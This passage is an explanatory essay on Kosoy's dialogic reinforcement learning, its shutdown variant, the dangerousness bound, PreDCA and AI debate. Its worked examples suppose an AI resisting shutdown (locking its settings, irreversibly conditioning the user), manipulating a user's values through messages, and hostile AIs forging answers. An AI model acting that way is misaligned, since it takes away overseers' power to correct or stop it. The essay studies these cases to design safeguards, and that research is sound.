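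The AI also acts in the world, and Kosoy has it start from a baseline policy, a fallback that people assume is fairly safe. This might be doing nothing or imitating a human. The AI departs from the baseline only when it has learned from the user's answers and its own observations that a departure is safe. The photo assistant could begin by leaving every file alone, then delete duplicates once it has learned what the user counts as a duplicate. The AI also has to work out when to ask and when to explore on its own, since some facts are easier to observe than to ask about.

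Both fallbacks have weaknesses. Doing nothing is safe for a photo library but not for a chemical plant with a leak. Imitation requires someone who can do the job, which reintroduces part of what delegative RL required of its advisor.

The user can also ask questions in ordinary language. The AI translates each question into F and argues both for and against its translation, again choosing the text by quantilization. If the user rejects the translation, the AI can try again. If they accept it, the AI answers as well as it can, though some answers may require a formal proof that it fails to find. Asking questions helps users answer the AI's questions and keeps them informed about what the AI plans to do. For example, before agreeing to a deletion, a user could ask, "Which of my plans would this make impossible?"

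Honest answers can also do harm. If a user asks what political advertising will look like in ten years, a detailed and accurate answer could include an advertisement persuasive enough to change the user's values, even if the AI didn't intend to change them. Kosoy considers two solutions. One is to limit the AI to short answers, which leaves less room for dangerous content but also less for useful detail. The other is to give the AI prior beliefs that let it recognize the danger, so that it can refuse to answer or censor its answer and tell the user it is withholding something. The second is more flexible, but it lets the AI decide what the user may know. A user who suspects that the AI is hiding a flaw in its plan can't check the missing part without being exposed to whatever it contains.

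### Answers that are missing, changing or contradictory

Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence, and deals separately with three ways in which answers fall short.

Sometimes the user can't or won't answer a question. The designers can assume that the questions the user can answer are enough, or they can lower the standard and compare the AI with an agent that knows every answer the user could give, rather than everything the user in some sense knows. The lower standard seems more realistic, but it gives a weaker guarantee to a user who can't put much into words.

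Users also change their minds, in which case the AI gives later answers priority over earlier ones. This rule is simple, but it gives anyone who wants to influence the AI an incentive to control the latest answer. Changes of mind that happen for no clear reason are also difficult to fit into the theory.

If the answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. Suppose the user gives a 90% chance of wanting some photo more than two years old in the next year, and later gives a 50% chance of wanting *any* photo on the phone in the same period. These can't both be right, because the second question covers old photos too. The user may have misheard one of the questions or never thought about the matter. Pointing out the conflict is more informative than averaging the two numbers.

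A user's changing answers are most troublesome when the AI has to do something it can't undo. Kosoy's commitment mechanism delays the decisive question until the AI has to commit itself. Suppose the phone keeps deleted photos in a bin for 30 days. The assistant can move photos there on the first day without asking for a final decision, then ask for a committed answer shortly before the bin empties, when the user has had almost a month to remember the album.

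Along with its question, the AI describes the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that nobody could improve in one respect without making them worse in another. For the photos, it might tell the user that they can free 40 GB and lose the pictures, free 15 GB and keep them, or free 40 GB and keep them for a monthly fee. Paying the same fee to free only 15 GB would not be on the list, because the user can do that without paying.

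The mechanism balances time to think against the danger of waiting. If the phone is about to stop recording a medical reading because its storage is full, the AI should ask at once and explain why. The user can later revise even a committed answer. If they change their mind after the bin has emptied, the AI can no longer reach the best outcome, but it should still do the best it can, perhaps by asking relatives for their copies. Kosoy calls this "subgame perfection", after the game theory idea that a good strategy remains good from every position, including those reached only by mistake.

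All this requires the AI to know in advance which actions are irreversible. The most important questions also come when the user has the least time left, and the AI writes the list of options. A list that leaves out the monthly fee would push many users towards losing the pictures, so the description of the frontier needs as much protection as the annotation does.

### Computations the user cannot run

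If the AI aims at what is best according to the user's knowledge, it seems to be limited to the user's own abilities. Nobody can compare 20,000 photos pixel by pixel in their head, so the user doesn't know which photos are duplicates. The AI would be of little use if it could only work with what the user already knows.

Kosoy avoids this by letting the user's knowledge refer to computations. For example, the user may believe that two photos are duplicates if and only if a certain program reports a match, without ever having run the program. The AI can run it and act on the result while remaining faithful to the user's beliefs. The same goes for a doctor who trusts equations about how a drug spreads through the body but can't solve them.

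The formal version, which Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, connects the learner to a universal computer, so it can experiment there as well as in the outside world. Suppose a simple but slow program correctly predicts the environment, and a long, complicated program gives the same predictions quickly. The AI would need a great deal of evidence to learn the complicated program from real-world observations alone. It can instead learn the simple program from a few observations and use its idle time to establish that the two programs agree. It can then rely on the fast program, and the user has to trust only the simple one.

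### Universe W

Each of these safeguards depends on assumptions, some of which may be false, so Kosoy describes a variant with an emergency stop. The AI gives a small prior probability to "universe W", in which all its assumptions are wrong and shutting down immediately is worth far more than anything else. The AI assumes that the user understands the formal question "W?" perfectly, without any annotation.

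The AI shuts down, without waiting for anyone to say yes, as soon as it thinks the probability that the user would say yes if asked at some future point when they are not corrupted is above a set threshold. This creates a loophole, since the AI could conclude that nearly every future is corrupt and ignore them all. Kosoy closes it by having the AI's prior beliefs favour shutdown in corrupt futures too. Universe W also gains probability when the AI notices a striking pattern that contradicts its assumptions, so the AI can shut down even if the user has noticed nothing.

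The threshold is hard to set. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the user says yes only because they are tired or annoyed. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such yes is about 26%, so an AI with a threshold of 10% would shut down on its first day. A threshold of 50% would prevent this, but it would let the AI continue when it thinks there is a 40% chance that the user will come to regret everything it is doing. The rule would work better with a short horizon or a way to discount careless answers, but this would require another assumption.

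Kosoy presents the variant only as extra protection for a system that is already close to safe. The variant fails if the user decides to stop the AI only after a disaster, for example after it has released other harmful AIs that its own shutdown would not affect. An instruction to undo everything before shutting down would be better, but nobody knows how to specify "everything" precisely. In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), Kosoy is fairly pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or stop an AI, because the concept is difficult to formalize.

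### Whether the design has too many parts

An early reader objected that the design has many parts, and suggested that it would look less complicated if someone proved it to be the general answer to some formal question. The complexity matters because designers can check a short list of assumptions one at a time, but safeguards that depend on each other can fail together. The AI's model of corruption influences which questions it asks, which of its answers it censors and which futures it counts when it considers shutting down, so one error in that model could weaken all three.

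Kosoy replied that alignment touches many aspects of the world and may not reduce to extremely simple assumptions. Most of the parts, on this account, each reflect something that the designers assume about the user:

| Assumption | Parts that follow from it |
|---|---|
| The user is an agent who uses language | The dialogue itself |
| A small fraction of possible messages could manipulate the user | Quantilization, counter-arguments and censored answers |
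| The user has limited access to their own knowledge and values | Handling of contradictory answers, and the commitment mechanism |
| The AI does not know in advance how the user communicates | Translation between F and ordinary language |
| The world is not entirely secure | The baseline policy, and again quantilization |

The last row is about the state of the world rather than the user. For the first row, Kosoy also tentatively makes the stronger claim that only agents who use language have values defined well enough to extend to situations they have never encountered. If so, agents without language would have no definite values to find out in such situations, and dialogue would be more than a convenient way to find out what people want.

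The reply gives a reason for each part of the design, which answers the charge that the design is arbitrary. It does not show that the parts work together, and Kosoy describes reducing them all to a simple core as a challenging research programme. The assumptions also vary widely in plausibility. Few people would dispute that users have limited access to their own values, but it is much less certain that only a tiny fraction of messages could manipulate users, and quantilization depends on this being true by a wide margin.

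By 2023 Kosoy's central proposal had changed to Physicalist Superimitation, later renamed Computational Superimitation. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* describes an AI that infers the user's values from the user's policy and then pursues those values more effectively than the user could. The AI draws only on the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has nothing to gain from changing them. The formal goal is still to do what is best according to the user's own values and beliefs, but the scheme depends on finding the user among the computations the universe is running, rather than on the user's answers to questions. Kosoy does not know how that would work in practice for a human.

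## What dialogic reinforcement learning would have to guarantee

The questions, annotations and fallbacks of dialogic RL all serve one formal goal, which Kosoy calls a subjective regret bound. An AI satisfies it if, in the long run, it does as well as the best possible policy, where the user's values decide what counts as doing well and the user's beliefs decide how likely each outcome is. Suppose the user's beliefs amount to a probability distribution μ over ways the world might be, and U(π) is the total reward, by the user's own reward function, that policy π earns in one of them. The subjective regret of π is then

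SR(π) = max over π′ of E_μ[U(π′)] − E_μ[U(π)]

and, with rewards scaled by (1 − γ) as before, it has to go to zero as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the user is 90% sure that the old laptop holds readable copies of the pre-2020 pictures. Deleting those pictures from the phone is then worth 2.3 on average, and deleting only duplicates is worth 4. The assistant can also have the user switch on the laptop to check, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Checking leads to a safe deletion worth 7 nine times out of ten, and otherwise to deleting only the duplicates, so it is worth 5.7 on average. An assistant that settles for the duplicates without checking therefore has a subjective regret of 1.7. If the user is 99% sure, deleting at once is worth about 6.5 and checking about 6.0, so an assistant that deletes without checking has no subjective regret, even if the laptop turns out to be dead.

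Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) defends judging an AI by its user's beliefs, even though these could be false. It argues that someone deciding which AI to run has only their own beliefs and values to decide with, so the rational choice is the AI that does best according to them. The AI can still end up better informed than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs and then sees more evidence. But if the user is certain that laptops never fail, an AI that shares this certainty can't learn otherwise, however many failed laptops it sees.

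The subjective standard also avoids the problem of the two levers, where no agent can guarantee low regret in both possible worlds. Some policy always does best on average over the user's beliefs. If the user is 99% sure that lever b is the fatal one, that policy is to pull a, and the AI only has to find out what the user believes before it touches either lever.

### Users who change their minds

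The definition assumes that the user has one set of beliefs, which changes only when evidence comes in, but real users are less consistent. Suppose the user puts the chance of needing the old pictures at 50% on Monday and 5% on Wednesday, having learned nothing in between. With the earlier rewards (10 for deleting everything if the user only wants space, −40 if they need the pictures, and 4 for deleting duplicates in either case), deleting everything is 19 points worse than deleting duplicates under Monday's beliefs and 3.5 points better under Wednesday's. No single prior gives both probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the regret has no definite value.

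Kosoy's fix is to treat the AI's whole lifetime as a game with many players. Each history, or sequence of actions and observations so far, has its own player, who chooses only the next action. The player has the user's beliefs and reward function as they are after that history. Together, the players' choices make up the AI's policy. The policy is an equilibrium if no player, given its beliefs and reward function, could do better by changing only its own action.

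Let V_h be what the equilibrium is worth to player h, and let Q_h(a) be what action a is worth to that player if the later players then make their equilibrium moves. The difference is a Bellman error, the loss from one wrong move. Regret adds up these errors over the histories that actually occur:

Regret = Σ_t γ^t · [V_{h_t} − Q_{h_t}(a_t)]

This is zero in equilibrium. For a user who updates by Bayes' rule, it equals the subjective regret defined above, so the new definition extends the old one. Kosoy turns it into a target for a learning algorithm by averaging it over an "ur-prior", the very broad beliefs the AI has before it knows anything about this particular user.

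The user's beliefs about their own future beliefs now affect what the AI should do. Suppose the user gives a 30% chance of needing the pictures, and the phone keeps deleted photos in its bin for 30 days. The value of waiting depends on what the user expects of themselves:

| Action on day 1 | User expects to know by day 30 | User expects to give in to storage warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything for good | −5 | −5 |
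| Delete duplicates only | 4 | 4 |
| Use the bin and ask again on day 30 | 8.2 | −5 |

In the first case, deleting only the duplicates produces a Bellman error of 4.2. In the second, it is the right move, because the day-1 user expects the day-30 user to delete everything regardless. The AI therefore leaves decisions to the later user to the extent that the present user trusts that later self. Kosoy notes that this makes the separate commitment mechanism unnecessary. The AI can work out from the user's current beliefs whether to wait, and sometimes, instead of waiting, it can predict what the user will come to think.

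An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for every player. Suppose sorting the photos takes 1 unit of effort today and brings a benefit of 1.8 later, and the user always counts later effort and benefits at half their value. Sorting today is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so today's player puts it off, and tomorrow's player does the same for the same reason. The photos never get sorted and regret is zero, even though each player would have liked the next one to sort them, which is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.8) = 0.4 when considered a day ahead. The repaired definition therefore inherits the user's inconsistency without resolving it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy raises the possibility that a person's successive selves would in effect act as one agent, because selves that reason alike can each expect the others to cooperate. The photos would then get sorted, but this is still a hope about how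 the theory will turn out.

### Learning what one values, and having one's values changed

Each player in the game has its own reward function, and the user can be uncertain about their current one. This lets Kosoy distinguish a user learning more about what they already value from a change in what they value, though the two look the same from outside.

Suppose again that the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the holiday pictures matter to them. The assistant could show them a few so that they find out. The present user values this at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Or it could send messages praising an empty phone for a month, until the user no longer cares either way and tells it to delete everything. The later user would be fully satisfied, but the present user, judging by their present values, scores the deletion at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so sending the messages is a large Bellman error.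 An AI in equilibrium therefore helps users discover their values and avoids altering them, even without a rule against manipulation.

The line between discovering one's values and changing them depends on what the user believes, and many real cases are close to it. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book about farming may describe it as seeing what they had cared about all along, or as becoming a different person. The AI should give them the book if they expect the first, and probably hide it if they expect the second, unless they already want to become that person. This rule gives little protection to a user who regards every change of mind as growth.

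### When the user is too complex to model

All this assumes realizability, which here means that the AI's starting beliefs include an accurate model of how the user thinks. If they don't, the regret bound is not guaranteed to hold.

Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of user, one who cares about pictures they open often and one who cares about pictures with faces in them, but the actual user cares about pictures their sister hasn't seen. The assistant will grow confident in whichever model fits the user's answers better, and delete pictures on that basis. A weak assistant does limited damage this way, and one that could fully model the user wouldn't make the mistake. Kosoy worries about the range in between, where an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but can't yet tell that it shouldn't. Every AI that improves gradually might have to pass through that range.

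Kosoy therefore adds a second criterion, which must hold alongside the first. No algorithm can guarantee good results for a user it can't model, but it might guarantee not to do much harm in any world that meets some basic assumptions, for example that the baseline policy and most questions are fairly safe and that people's beliefs don't change too fast.

The definition compares two policies that differ until some event S that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. The first policy follows the baseline until S, and the second follows the AI's learning algorithm until S. From then on, both switch to whatever policy is best by the user's beliefs and values. The "S-dangerousness" of the algorithm is the expected value of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or negative, running the AI until S did no harm on balance. For users whose beliefs shift, Kosoy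 writes the difference as a sum of Bellman errors before S and scores each one by the beliefs and preferences the user has at that moment.

### The shutdown example

Kosoy illustrates the idea with a user who tries to shut the AI down. The baseline policy is to comply. The AI could also resist in a way that does no lasting damage, say by locking its settings page, or it could do something irreversible to the user so that they stop trying. The following numbers are invented. With the AI off, each day is worth 1 to the user. Reversible resistance halves that for as long as it lasts. On day 30 a corrected AI arrives (event S), and with its help each day is worth 3 until day 1,000. If the old AI has permanently conditioned the user not to replace it, each day is still worth only 1.

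| Response to the shutdown order | Value up to day 30 | Value after day 30 | S-dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 30 | 2,910 | 0 |
| Resist reversibly for 2 days, then comply | 29 | 2,910 | 1 |
| Resist reversibly until day 30 | 15 | 2,910 | 15 |
| Resist irreversibly | 30 | 970 | 1,940 |

With a limit of 5, the AI may stall for at most ten days and can never resist irreversibly. The limit has to hold for every possible S, so a late S doesn't help the AI. If the corrected AI came on day 100, resisting until then would have a dangerousness of 50.

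The table also shows why the definition needs S. Without it, we would compare an AI that stays off permanently with an AI that conditions the user. Both leave the user with 1,000 points over 1,000 days, so the dangerousness would be zero. This would miss the harm, which consists entirely of losing what a better AI could have done later.

The figures come from the user's own beliefs, and in this example Kosoy assumes they favour the shutdown. If the user pressed the button by accident and thinks the AI's help is worth 2 a day, stalling could have *negative* dangerousness. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee obedience. Kosoy still considers it much better in this respect than the assistance game, which guarantees nothing when the robot's hypotheses don't include the truth.

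The designers of a low-dangerousness AI could also let it use methods that nobody understands, provided it produced a formal certificate of safety for each action. They would then have to trust only the program that checks the certificates, which needs no AI. They would need the regret bound only to show that the AI is also useful. However, the untrusted part of the AI might still run a program that attacks the computer itself instead of acting through the AI's ordinary outputs. Kosoy hopes to prevent this with the external computer of Turing reinforcement learning, if the core of the AI is too weak to create such a program alone.

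A proponent of attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, thought it was close or even identical to the dangerousness bound. Kosoy saw some similarity but pointed out that attainable utility preservation is a particular way to modify a learning algorithm, while the dangerousness bound is a condition that any algorithm either meets or fails. The bound formalizes the requirement that running the AI shouldn't make matters worse than not running it. The penalty might be one way to meet this condition, but someone would have to prove that.

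### Whether any AI could meet the dangerousness bound

To argue that the bound is achievable, Kosoy treats a user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. The AI draws questions at random from some fixed distribution, predicts the user's answers, and then asks the questions. If its predictions keep proving correct, it has learned something reliable about the user without assuming anything about what users are like. For example, if it predicts 300 answers correctly in a row, it can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions from that distribution is below 1%. After 3,000 correct answers in a row, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The AI then takes only actions that this tested knowledge shows to be safe. If it never finds a model that predicts the answers, it stays with the baseline, which makes it useless but harmless.

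The guarantee covers the average question from the distribution. But an AI about to do something drastic needs the answer to one particular question, which may be quite unlike the average and may be among the 1% that it gets wrong. Kosoy also concedes that questions don't map to fixed answers, since the answers to two ordinary questions can depend on which comes first. She thinks this does little harm because, if a user's beliefs are muddled enough to allow several equally good interpretations, any of them should be good enough for the AI to learn.

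Kosoy herself raises a deeper objection. Suppose the AI does need to argue against its own annotations, as it does in dialogic RL. It can become sure that the user would say yes to a question, but to rely on that yes, it must also be sure that no rebuttal would turn it into a no. No number of tests can establish this in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. If the AI tries 300 random ones and none changes the user's answer, up to 1% of the strings, or 10⁵⁸, could still change it, and a single sentence about the sister's birthday is enough to do so.

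The dangerousness bound and the debate safeguard may be incompatible, at least in their full forms. Designers could omit the counter-arguments and trust unchallenged annotations, or include the counter-arguments and accept a weaker guarantee, such as one that covers only rebuttals somebody could find with reasonable effort. Kosoy leaves open whether dialogic RL needs debate.

### What the AI's options mean to the user

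The AI asks the user what would happen if it took one action or another. The user finds it strange to have beliefs about this, because they chose the AI and other people may know how it works.

Suppose cloud storage is worth 12 to the user, and the storage company inspects the assistant's program before setting a price. It charges 10 to an assistant that would pay any price up to 12, and 5 to one that refuses to pay more than 5. Once the company has asked for 10, paying looks sensible because the user still gains 2. But a user who could choose the assistant's program in advance would choose the one with the limit of 5, and gain 7. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects you not to take a second box.

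Kosoy's solution is to treat the AI's entire policy as an action of the user. The user's beliefs then say, for each policy the AI could have, what is likely to follow. To make this usable for an AI that picks one action at a time, Kosoy translates it into a game against an imaginary opponent, "Murphy", who wants the AI to do badly:

1. Murphy guesses the AI's policy.
2. The world behaves as the user expects it to behave towards an AI with the guessed policy.
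3. If the AI ever acts differently from the guess, it goes straight to "Nirvana", an imaginary state of maximal reward forever.

Murphy gains nothing from a wrong guess that the AI can expose. If Murphy mistakes the stubborn assistant for a pliable one, the company asks for 10, and the assistant refuses and reaches Nirvana. Murphy therefore guesses correctly, the price is 5, and the stubborn assistant is guaranteed a gain of 7, compared with only 2 for the pliable one. An AI that prepares for the worst Murphy can do will choose the stubborn policy, as the user would have wanted. One reader found Nirvana mathematically distasteful, and Kosoy replied that a version without it would be welcome.

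The translation has to happen somewhere in the conversation. Either someone must explain to the user what the AI's hypothetical questions mean, or the formal language must refer to the user's own choice of program from the beginning. The second option seems much easier on users, since few will want to learn about Murphy before a task like clearing out their photos.

Kosoy also claims an advantage over schemes in which an AI predicts what a person would write after thinking about a problem for a long time. In some of the futures the AI considers, a hostile AI has taken over and is writing the answer. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, a forecast of what the user will write ten years from now has nearly a 10% chance of being the hostile AI's text, which could do damage in the present. Kosoy calls this an attack from the future. Designers can shorten the period by stringing together many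 brief forecasts, but this doesn't help against a hostile AI that might appear right away. In dialogic RL, the AI instead judges forecasts by what the present user believes. A user who knows that their future answers might be forged gives them less weight, and so does the AI. The argument is sensible, but the protection extends only to users who have thought of the danger, or whose AI has asked them about it.

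### Byrnes's doubts about the Bayesian starting point

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, wrote a long, sympathetic examination of Kosoy's approach, and Kosoy added replies. Byrnes describes the approach as starting from the properties a safe AI should have and then looking for algorithms that provably have them. Many other researchers start from a likely algorithm and ask how it might go wrong.

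Byrnes first questions the picture of an AI as a list of hypotheses whose probabilities go up and down, since many successful learning algorithms look nothing like that. Kosoy answers that the picture is a standard for the AI's performance, not a description of its internal workings. An algorithm that doesn't explicitly use a prior can still have low regret relative to one, as simple versions of Q-learning do. Kosoy also holds that any genuine reinforcement learning algorithm must perform well relative to some natural prior, including algorithms built on deep learning, for which nobody yet knows how to describe the prior.

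Even as a standard, it runs into the problem of realizability again. No hypothesis an AI can hold will be exactly true of the real world, if only because the world contains the computer the AI runs on. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed with Alex Appel, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst of them. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and a hypothesis could be that every odd-numbered bit is zero, with the other bits left unspecified. This hypothesis can be true even if the rest of the sequence is too complicated for any computer. The game against Murphy applies the same idea.

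Byrnes also finds the proofs suspiciously easy. A regret bound would show, without any analysis of off switches, that an AI doesn't seize control of its own, because doing so would score badly. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a security proof covers every possible attack without listing any, and all the difficulty lies in the proof and its assumptions. The analogy seems sound but limited, because cryptographers have working protocols whose assumptions have survived decades of attempts to break them, while the corresponding assumptions about users have had no such test.

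Their most substantial disagreement is about where the AI's good ideas come from. Byrnes argues that an AI able to invent new concepts, as a human scientist does, has to learn which thoughts are worth having, and so needs reinforcement learning that rewards thoughts. Such a learner pursues goals while it is still forming its picture of the world, and might find it useful to disable its off switch long before it has a list of hypotheses that a theorem could apply to. Byrnes therefore expects that building a good prior is almost as hard as the whole safety problem. Kosoy agrees about rewarding thoughts and says that Turing reinforcement learning, in which running a computation is itself an action, attempts to formalize this. Kosoy also says that an AI that develops its own goals appears in the theory as a malign hypothesis in the prior.

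Kosoy's replies show that the framework can represent each of Byrnes's problems, but not that it solves them. If Byrnes is right, any proof of a regret bound for a highly capable AI will have to deal with these problems one by one, and the present proofs are elegant because they describe simple agents.

### What Kosoy has proved

Kosoy states the subjective regret bound and the dangerousness bound as targets but proves neither for dialogic RL. She proposes that other researchers begin by fixing the sets of actions, queries and annotations, looking for the simplest assumptions that allow any interesting bound, and proving what no algorithm can achieve.

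Some related results exist. The delegative RL theorem shows that a learner that knows the reward function can avoid traps with a little help. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, derives a regret bound for an agent that can't see its reward but can estimate it at any moment through an experiment, which may have drawbacks. This is fairly close to an AI that asks its user how things are going. But a user, unlike an experiment, may misunderstand the question or change their answer under pressure, and dialogic RL is meant to handle these difficulties.

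*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when an environment contains traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. This holds even for a small number of fully predictable hypotheses. An AI that knew everything its user believed could therefore still be unable to work out what to do in a reasonable time. A realistic bound will need further assumptions about the user's beliefs or a lower standard than the best policy.

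Kosoy said in a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo that she wants proofs because experimental trends can break without warning as AI systems become more capable, and without a theory nobody can tell when. She also expected AI that threatens human survival to be several decades away, which would leave time for the mathematics. That estimate looks optimistic now, and the case for proving everything first depends heavily on it.

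### What became of the dialogue

In March 2021 Kosoy restated the idea behind dangerousness as the Hippocratic principle: an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, by the user's own beliefs. Formally, for every event T at which someone might measure the outcome,

E_υ[ max(0, E[V(T) | user acts] − E[V(T) | AI acts]) ] ≤ ε

where υ is a possible universe drawn from the AI's prior, V is the value of the outcome to the user, and ε is small. Because of the maximum, a gain in one possible universe can't make up for a loss in another.

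Kosoy's example of an AI that would satisfy the principle is Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user and the AI share the same controls, as in delegative RL. The user works on a task and repeatedly reports a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure by each future date if they continue alone. The AI learns to predict what the user might do next and how each move would change the reports. It then takes over for a short period and quantilizes, using the user's likely behaviour as the trusted distribution and the user's forecast at the end of the period as the score.

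The timeline matters because people want help with tasks at which they expect to fail. Suppose the user gives themselves a 10% chance of eventual success, and the AI picks from the best hundredth of the user's possible careers. Corruption counts as failure, so the 90% chance of failure limits the risk of corruption only to D/q = 0.9/0.01 = 90, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Over the next hour, the user expects only a 0.01% chance of failure, so the AI can pick from the best hundredth of what the user might do in that hour with at most a 1% risk of corruption. If this raises the honest forecast to 13%, the real chance of success is about 12.9%, still well above 10%. The AI then repeats the process from the new position.

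This requires much less of the user than delegative RL does, since the user may blunder into traps and need not know the best move. But the user must be well calibrated about the near future. If the true risk in that hour is 1% and the user says 0.01%, the 1% limit effectively becomes 100%. One reader worried that such an AI could make progress only through positions that people recognize as good, while chess programs win partly with moves that look bad to humans. Kosoy accepted that it might lose to an unconstrained AI, though it would play far better than its user.

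This scheme reduces dialogue to one repeated question about how likely the user is to succeed and by when. It no longer includes the formal language or its annotations.

The next scheme, PreDCA (short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), does not use questions. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which programs are running and which of them are agents with goals. It then looks for its own precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. It rejects any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation built to deceive it. It serves the goals of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses. PreDCA was the forerunner of the superimitation scheme. Kosoy acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may be flawed, that nobody has a good enough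 way to classify precursors, and that once the AI is confident about whose goals it serves, it defers to those people only as far as their goals require.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the scheme depends entirely on one mathematical formalization being right. It attributes this to Kosoy's view that some lock-in of today's choices is inevitable, so the best anyone can do is choose well what to lock in. Mistakes were easier to correct in dialogic RL, because a user who noticed that the AI had misunderstood could say so.

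The later version still uses something like conversation, but only to identify the user, not to learn what they want. The AI looks for the agent with whom it has the shortest and tightest loop of cause and effect. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI that starts running in a room with one person, who reads everything it prints on a terminal while it watches them through a camera. Whether the AI would come to share the user's beliefs now depends on an unproved conjecture that two agents of the right kind end up with similar beliefs if they are in the same universe and have similar priors and mostly the same evidence.

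Kosoy has since worked mainly on the foundations. Kosoy's papers from 2025 include one on "ambiguous online learning", where a learner may give several answers at once and mainly needs one of them to be right. Another, with Appel as first author, is on regret bounds for decisions when each choice leads to a set of possible probability distributions. Both concern agents learning about a world too complicated to model exactly, the difficulty that kept the subjective regret bound from guaranteeing anything, but neither involves a user who answers questions.

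## Debate between AIs before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge only has to give a verdict, whereas users in dialogic RL have to put what they know and want into answers. Kosoy borrows the idea of debate for the arguments against annotations, but in the 2018 paper debate is the whole training method.

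Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's false claim pass. The system trains by self-play, with the same network playing both sides. Reinforcement learning favours whatever wins, so the opponent improves along with the player. Because human time is scarce, a reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

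Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Suppose a user wants to know how many of the 20,000 photos on their phone are exact copies of an earlier one. They can't compare them all by eye. One debater, Alice, says 3,000, and the other, Bob, says 2,900. Alice must now say how many of the 3,000 are in each half of the library, and Bob picks a half where Alice's count is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half:

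| Photos in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20,000 | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 950 | 870 |
| … | … | … |
| 7,312 only | 1 | 0 |

After at most 15 halvings, they disagree about a single photo. Alice says that photo 7,312 is a copy of photo 7,310. The user looks at both, sees that someone's eyes are shut in only one of them, and declares Bob the winner. Alice had been counting near-identical shots as copies. The user settles a dispute about 20,000 photos by checking some sums and looking at two pictures. If Alice's counts had all been right, Bob would have had no winning reply. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

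### What the theory promises

To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. H alone can answer only questions that are easy for it. If an AI may submit a solution for H to check, H can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If a second AI may reply, the answer is yes when some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds a layer:

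there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here q is the question and the x's are the debaters' statements. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

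The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies H without error. Optimal play matters because a debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters chose the best moves. If Alice has miscounted a single photo and Bob guesses at each step which half contains it, Bob will find it in about one in 20,000 debates, and Alice will win the rest with a false count.

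Later theorems assume less powerful debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its strategy has to run within a time limit. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. If a circuit with a million gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect only about 23 bits of the transcript, though this count doesn't include the work of understanding them.

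### Human judges

The experiment in the 2018 paper used programs and images, without people or language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that could see the whole digit argued for different answers by revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels revealed in a debate, it was right 88.9% of the time if the program defending the wrong answer had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not.

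Random pixels are a weak baseline. A follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Consultancy is also the usual baseline in experiments with people.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

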